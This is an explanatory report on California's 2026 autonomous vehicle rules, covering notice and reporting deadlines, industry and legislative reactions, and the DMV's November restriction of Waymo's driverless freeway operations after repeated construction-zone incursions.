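Under the April draft, a company's deadline for forwarding a notice of noncompliance to the DMV ran from when the officer issued it. Waymo pointed out that a mailed notice might arrive late. The company now has the same amount of time, counted from when it receives the notice. During a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice with the car's registration papers or hand it to a company representative at the scene. In other cases, the officer mails it to the company within 72 hours and sends the DMV a copy.

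This is fairer to companies, but it creates a problem with notices left in empty cars. The California DMV said that a company has no duty to report a notice it never receives, but did not make clear whether a company receives a notice when the officer leaves it in the car or when an employee finds it. If the 24-hour deadline for a priority notice starts only when an employee finds it, the notice could sit in the car for days first. Nuro proposed sending notices electronically to the company and the DMV at the same time, which would have avoided this delay. Nuro also wanted a formal process for disputing notices, but the DMV said that companies could contest a notice by meeting with it, as they already do.

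Several companies asked for more time to answer the DMV's demands for information. Zoox asked for 7 business days instead of 72 hours to answer a Preliminary Information Notice, and 21 business days instead of 10 to answer a Request for Information. Volkswagen was willing to report immediate safety measures within 72 hours if it had longer to find the cause. The DMV went further, removing both deadlines and requiring companies to make a good faith effort to respond within a reasonable time, given the nature and scope of the request.

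The DMV can still demand a faster answer when there is an imminent hazard, so the change matters most in less urgent cases. In those cases, the DMV will have to show that a company's delay was unreasonable, which is much harder to prove than a missed deadline. The longer deadlines that Zoox proposed would have met most of the companies' concerns.

Waymo and Zoox wanted the DMV to stop acting on unverified reports. The DMV said it would not burden companies over vague or unsubstantiated allegations, but it kept its list of reasons for sending a preliminary notice. It refused Waymo's request for hearings within 10 to 15 days of an immediate suspension or restriction, saying the existing procedures were adequate. It also rejected a proposal from two members of the public to call a hearing after more than three accidents, because it considered a fixed count too rigid.

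Some of the revisions strengthened the DMV's position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted it to rely on manufacturers' own certifications when deciding whether a car counts as autonomous. The DMV refused and listed other evidence it could use, such as demonstrations, media reports and findings by other regulators. It also expanded its grounds for suspending a deployment permit to cover misleading information in any submission to the DMV, not only in the permit application.

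## Adoption in April 2026 and the first use of the new powers

The new rules took effect in stages after their approval on 28 April 2026. California DMV director Steve Gordon said in the department's announcement that they would support the industry's growth while "adding additional accountability for AV manufacturers." Just over six months later, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. This appears to be the first time it used its power to restrict a permit.

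### Effective dates

Some provisions applied immediately. The testing rules that the California DMV adopted, and the matching deployment rules, give later dates for the others.

| Date | What began for passenger cars |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2026 | Staged permits, safety cases, permit restrictions, demands for information, collision reports for deployed cars |
| 1 July 2026 | Notices of noncompliance, 30-second emergency phone and voice links, emergency geofencing messages |
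| 26 August 2026 | Monthly testing reports on miles, system failures, immobilizations and hard braking |

The testing rules set the last date at 120 days after the rules took effect, so 26 August is correct only if they took effect on the day of approval. On that schedule, companies with testing permits should have filed monthly reports for at least September and October by early December. The reporting sections set no deadline for the DMV to publish these reports.

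Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the first reports on deployed cars cover July to September 2026, the first full calendar quarter after the rules took effect. The rules list 30 September as a filing date, but a company filing then would have to count its miles and immobilizations on the day the quarter ended. It is unclear whether companies may wait until the next filing date, 31 December.

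The schedule also seems to leave a gap in the testing record. The California DMV announced the last annual report under the old rules in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That report covered more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025. The new monthly reports start in late August 2026, and no interim report covers the nearly nine months in between. A company applying for its first deployment permit must supply 12 months of data, which will fill the gap for that company only.

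The DMV's announcement went further than its rules on geofencing. The DMV said that cars already inside a closed area must leave, no others may enter, and violations could lead to a restriction or suspension. The rules only require the company to send the instruction in time, so the company has not clearly broken them if a car then gets stuck inside the area.

### Reactions and legal threats

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had won many of the changes in the two revisions, but its public response was neutral. It said it was reviewing the final rules and appreciated the chance to help shape them, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* included a warmer statement that companies now had "a clear, workable path to test and deploy."

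The law firm Covington noted that the rules leave much to the DMV's judgment. To grant a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk," a term the rules do not define. Covington also warned that routine business decisions, such as adding a car model or changing the days of operation, could slow a company down because they require an amended deployment permit and therefore more test miles.

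Covington expected challenges to the rules. The Teamsters union in California had vowed legal action, and leading state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn or otherwise negate the rules. The same two articles of the regulations cover trucks and passenger cars, so a court ruling against the whole package would remove the passenger-car rules too, though a ruling on the truck provisions alone would not necessarily affect them.

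Companies could also challenge the rules under federal law. Covington named two requirements that NHTSA's authority over vehicle design might override: the two-way voice device for emergency crews and the indicator that shows when the system is driving. Both also appear in state statutes, so a company would have to successfully challenge the statutes as well as the DMV's rules to avoid these requirements.

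NHTSA was also working on its own rules for automated vehicles. On 6 May 2026, it sent a proposed rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, as part of a broader effort to update safety standards and exemptions, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). A federal standard generally displaces a different state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, so new federal rules could strengthen the argument that Covington described. They would have less effect on the DMV's power to decide where and when a company may operate.

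### The Assembly hearing

The California State Assembly's transportation committee held a hearing on the new rules on 8 June. The background paper welcomed the DMV's less drastic enforcement options but raised several doubts about the rest of the package.

Two of them concerned remote staff. The DMV told the committee that it accepts foreign driver's licenses, so companies can employ these workers outside the United States. The rules limit the working hours of remote drivers for trucks but not for passenger cars. California's taxi and ride-hailing drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours within a day. The DMV kept individual permits for remote drivers because they can control a car themselves, which would also be a reason to limit their hours.

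The paper also describes a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which shows what the new emergency duties might change. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and on one call they waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

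Since 1 July, the 30-second limit has applied to such calls, and officials can close an area with a geofencing message instead of calling about each car. Waymo would still need enough staff to handle hundreds of stopped cars at once, and the DMV dropped the requirement that companies describe their staffing for retrieving cars.

The new immobilization reports would probably have excluded most of the 1,593 stops. A stop does not count if the car drives on by itself, and according to the Assembly paper, Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot.

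### Is a notice of noncompliance a ticket?

A notice of noncompliance carries no fine. A driver who collects enough traffic tickets can lose their license, but no set number of notices causes a company to lose its permit. News outlets ran headlines saying that driverless cars could now get citations, and the DMV itself announced that police could "cite AV companies for moving violations," which makes a notice sound more like an ordinary ticket than it is.

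Parking tickets do cost robotaxi companies money, because a city can charge them to the vehicle without identifying a driver. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 each, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). Waymo can therefore be fined more for parking illegally than for running a red light.

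The Assembly paper called it unclear what the DMV might do after receiving a notice, but the adopted rules keep the draft's powers to demand information and to act against a company that fails to respond. The committee's doubt is more justified for the violation itself, because a traffic violation alone is not among the listed grounds for suspending a deployment permit. The DMV would need another ground, such as a finding that the cars pose an unreasonable risk.

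The notice therefore works mainly as a formal complaint to the DMV. The threat of losing access to some roads may matter more to a large company than a fine of a few hundred dollars, but only if the DMV follows up. A fine would follow each proven violation without the DMV having to investigate.

The Assembly paper also raised the concern that police do not have to send the DMV a copy of a notice. This is true only of traffic stops, since the adopted rules require officers to send a copy in other cases. It is unclear how many notices police have issued since July, and the DMV's count could be too low if companies fail to forward some.

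### Waymo's first freeway pause

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. The company stopped using freeways in May and filed a recall with NHTSA in June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The remedy was a software update, and the cars were to avoid freeways until they received it.

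Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company returned to freeways later in the year.

In November, a DMV spokesperson referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed incidents on 18 May. The phrase leaves unclear whether the DMV had ordered the restrictions. Waymo said in June that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. The Assembly paper, published three weeks after the incidents, says the DMV had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Waymo therefore probably imposed the May restrictions itself, though the DMV could have imposed one without announcing it.

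If they were voluntary, the DMV relied on Waymo's cooperation in May, much as it had relied on Cruise's when that company's cars blocked streets in August 2023, although it now had the power to order the change. It could also have suspended the cars under the open recall once Waymo filed it, but this would have taken them off city streets too, where the recall did not identify a problem with construction zones.

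### The November restriction

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Potter writes, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to slow traffic or clear the road ahead. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

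The date of the second incident is uncertain. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) places it on 10 November, which would mean the DMV acted the next day.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in California. It applied to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo could not keep sending empty cars onto freeways as tests. The company could still test there with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and its service on city streets continued.

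The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an imminent hazard. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The spokesperson said the incident on Interstate 280 also contributed to the decision.

In the Cruise case, the DMV acted after a car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo said the incident on US 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so the DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on what could happen if the cars kept entering work zones. The imminent hazard test has therefore not stopped the DMV from acting before someone gets hurt, although no hearing officer or court is known to have reviewed its reasoning.

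It is unclear which of two applicable sections of the deployment rules the DMV relied on. Section 228.22 lets the DMV immediately restrict a deployment permit, but it describes a hazard from "autonomous vehicle testing," apparently because the DMV reused wording from the testing rules. Section 228.24 refers to hazards from deployment, which fits the case better, but it also keeps the clause from the April 2025 draft that requires a company to stop deploying "affected" vehicles after a restriction. Waymo's city service continued, so the DMV either used Section 228.22 or read "affected" to mean only cars on freeways.

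The restriction became public on 17 November, six days after it took effect. The deployment rules require a company to tell people who own its vehicles about a restriction, but this doesn't help robotaxi passengers.

Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, although the DMV's order applied only in California. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

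Waymo replied that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents" and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. The record supports the DMV's description better, because Waymo's recall report listed more than a dozen similar entries, and three more cars entered a single closure after the company returned to freeways. Those three entries could share one cause, such as a closure missing from the cars' maps, but a fault that affects several cars at once is also concerning.

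Waymo has also pointed to its safety record in earlier disputes. It reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. These figures are useful for judging the service as a whole, but they are little help in judging how it handles construction zones, because crash counts don't include cars that drive past workers without hitting anyone.

The DMV's new routine reports have the same weakness. They would not include a deployed car that enters a work zone and drives out again, because that is neither a collision nor an immobilization, and companies do not report hard braking by deployed cars. The DMV would have to learn of the incident from the company, police, road crews or the public. Its power to demand information after a credible report therefore matters more here than the quarterly data.

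### Conditions for returning to freeways

The restriction has no end date. KQED reported that it would stay in place until Waymo showed it had taken effective corrective action. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This goes beyond the work-zone entries, which were the main ground for the order. The DMV has not said what evidence would be enough.

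Waymo does not have to apply for a new permit, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied from Waymo's data that the problem is fixed. A company adding freeways to its deployment permit for the first time would need 25,000 more test miles, but the rules set no mileage for lifting a restriction. Waymo can gather evidence on freeways with specialists in the driver's seat, but they may have to take over before it is clear what the car would have done on its own.

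Waymo could also contest the order, but a company has only five days after receiving an immediate restriction on a deployment permit to request a hearing. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its deadline was 16 November, the day before the restriction became public. The testing rules allow 60 days for a hearing request, so Waymo may have longer to contest the restriction on its driverless testing permit. The DMV had apparently not changed the order by early December.
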